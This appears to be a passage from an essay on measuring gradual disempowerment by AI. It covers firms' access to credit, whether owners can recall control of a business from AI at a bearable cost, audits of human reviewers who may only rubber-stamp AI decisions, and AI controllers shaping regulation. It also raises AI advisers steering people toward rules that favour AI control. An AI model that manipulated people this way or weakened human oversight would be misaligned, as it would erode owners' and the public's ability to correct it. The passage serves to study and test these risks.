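A low rejection rate would be poor evidence that outside firms have access to loans, since firms that expect a refusal may stop applying. A drop in lending to outside firms would not prove unfair exclusion either, because the AI may have learned to recognise bad projects. The performance of rejected firms that find money elsewhere would help show whether the AI was right to reject them.

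Access matters for savers as well as borrowers. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in several leading AI companies. Another replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour wealthy insiders over everyone else. If that is right, data on who may invest would be better evidence of inequality between people than of a transfer of power to AI.

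### Can owners recall control at a bearable cost?

The best evidence would come from a company handing a randomly chosen part of its business back to people for a few months each year and recording the cost and the results. The company could then estimate *K* and *F*, the two numbers that set the owners' guaranteed income in the illustration. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists indicators that cost less to collect, such as how often people override or reverse automated decisions, how complete the records are, and whether the people affected can appeal.

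A legal right to switch off the AI tells us little about how much the company would lose by using that right. An override rate of 1% is reassuring if 1% of the AI's decisions are bad, but alarming if 10% are. The company can test its reviewers by adding 50 deliberately bad decisions to the queue. If they catch only 5 rather than 45, they are mostly just approving the AI's work instead of checking it.

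A successful drill at one company may also mislead us about the whole economy. One company can hire experienced managers from others, but if every company recalled its AI at once, there might be far too few experienced managers. Recall could cost an owner 20 if only that owner did it, and much more if every owner did.

### Does the controller shape the rules or weaken the alternatives?

Business groups may help to keep courts and markets weak, and an AI's advantage could likewise come partly from rules and habits that its own use has encouraged. Relevant evidence includes lobbying records, draft regulations, the number of training posts for junior staff, and how easily a company can move its data to another system. This evidence should cover many kinds of rules, because a controller may support some reforms and resist others, as Korean groups did.

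The rules may not be safe even if AI agents do no lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation and can use their profits to influence governments and public opinion. The alternatives to AI can also weaken without anyone intending it, for instance when every company stops training junior staff because AI is cheaper.

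A lack of public opposition is just as hard to interpret. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences. People may support rules that favour AI control because the rules work well, or because AI advisers persuaded them. Researchers could test for persuasion by giving similar groups AI advisers from different developers and seeing whether the groups come to favour different rules.
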